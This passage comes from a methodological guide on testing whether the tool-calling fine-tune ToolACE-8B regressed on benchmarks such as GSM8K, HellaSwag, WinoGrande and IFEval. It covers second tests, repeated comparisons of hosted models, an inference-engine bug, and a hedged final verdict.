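- The likelihood scores match the parent's but the written replies stay unreadable under every reasonable prompt. The model still has the ability, but users can't get at it, which is a regression for them.
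- The likelihood scores fall as well. The model has then probably lost some of the ability itself.

### Step 7: Look for the same fall on another test

A real loss of an ability should appear on more than one test of it, but a second test is useful only if it doesn't share the suspected fault. HellaSwag and WinoGrande both test common sense, and scores on both fell by about a third. The same harness extracted both sets of answers from generated text, so a single fault could have lowered both scores.

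CommonSenseQA could have served as a second test here. Liu and colleagues ran it, but they don't say which of their benchmarks showed negligible degradation, and they may have marked it differently. For programming, MBPP would be the natural second test, as it was in the FunReason study. For arithmetic, a set of new word problems would also guard against memorised answers.

Supervised fine-tuning on other narrow skills usually lowers IFEval scores too, which supports treating ToolACE-8B's drop as a real regression. Formatting problems are also a weaker reason to dismiss this drop, because following the requested format is a large part of what IFEval measures.

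### Step 8: For a hosted model, repeat the test and run the old version alongside

ToolACE-8B's weights are public, so a tester can hold them fixed. With a commercial model, the company can change the servers, the default settings or even the weights between runs while keeping the same model name. The tester should therefore alternate between the old and new versions, sending both the same questions on several days and through more than one host where possible. If both versions' scores drop on the same day, the cause is the service or the test. If only the new version is worse, and stays worse across days and hosts, the difference probably lies in the model. The tester should save the exact model name, date and settings with each reply, because nobody can rerun the old version once the company withdraws it.

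Open models need a shorter version of this step. When Kübler and colleagues tested a ready-made 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 17.7% on average, compared with 57.2% for the original. The fall was highly significant under McNemar's test. They then tried some of the questions in a second inference engine, where the fall was much smaller. They suspect a bug in the first engine, which no statistical test on the original run could have revealed.

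Testing ToolACE-8B on a second engine would be a sensible precaution, though not the first priority. Wang and colleagues tested all the Llama models with the same harness, and their own LoKI models got normal scores, so a general fault in the serving software is unlikely.

### The verdict on ToolACE-8B

ToolACE-8B probably got worse at some general tasks, but by less than the 16.1% average suggests. The best-supported loss is in arithmetic, where the number of problems solved fell by about 6%. The loss in instruction following is probably real too. The HumanEval results don't settle whether programming got worse, and knowledge, as measured by TriviaQA, hardly changed. The drop on GSM8K was too large to call "negligible" under Wang and colleagues' conditions, although Liu and colleagues may have measured a smaller one under theirs.

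Most of the uncertainty comes from the two common-sense tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. If their falls were entirely artefacts and the other four were real, the average relative loss over the six tests would be 4.7%. If the whole HellaSwag fall were real, the average would be at most 14.2%, because lost ability can't push WinoGrande below 50%. The true figure could be lower than 4.7% if the model also lost some marks on GSM8K and HumanEval because its answers were unreadable.

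The check still missing is step 6, which involves reading ToolACE-8B's replies on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, then scoring both models on those tests by likelihood. Publishing the results for each question would also allow McNemar's test on all six benchmarks. Even a confirmed loss would not show that training on function calls caused it, because neither team trained the same parent model on an equal amount of unrelated material.
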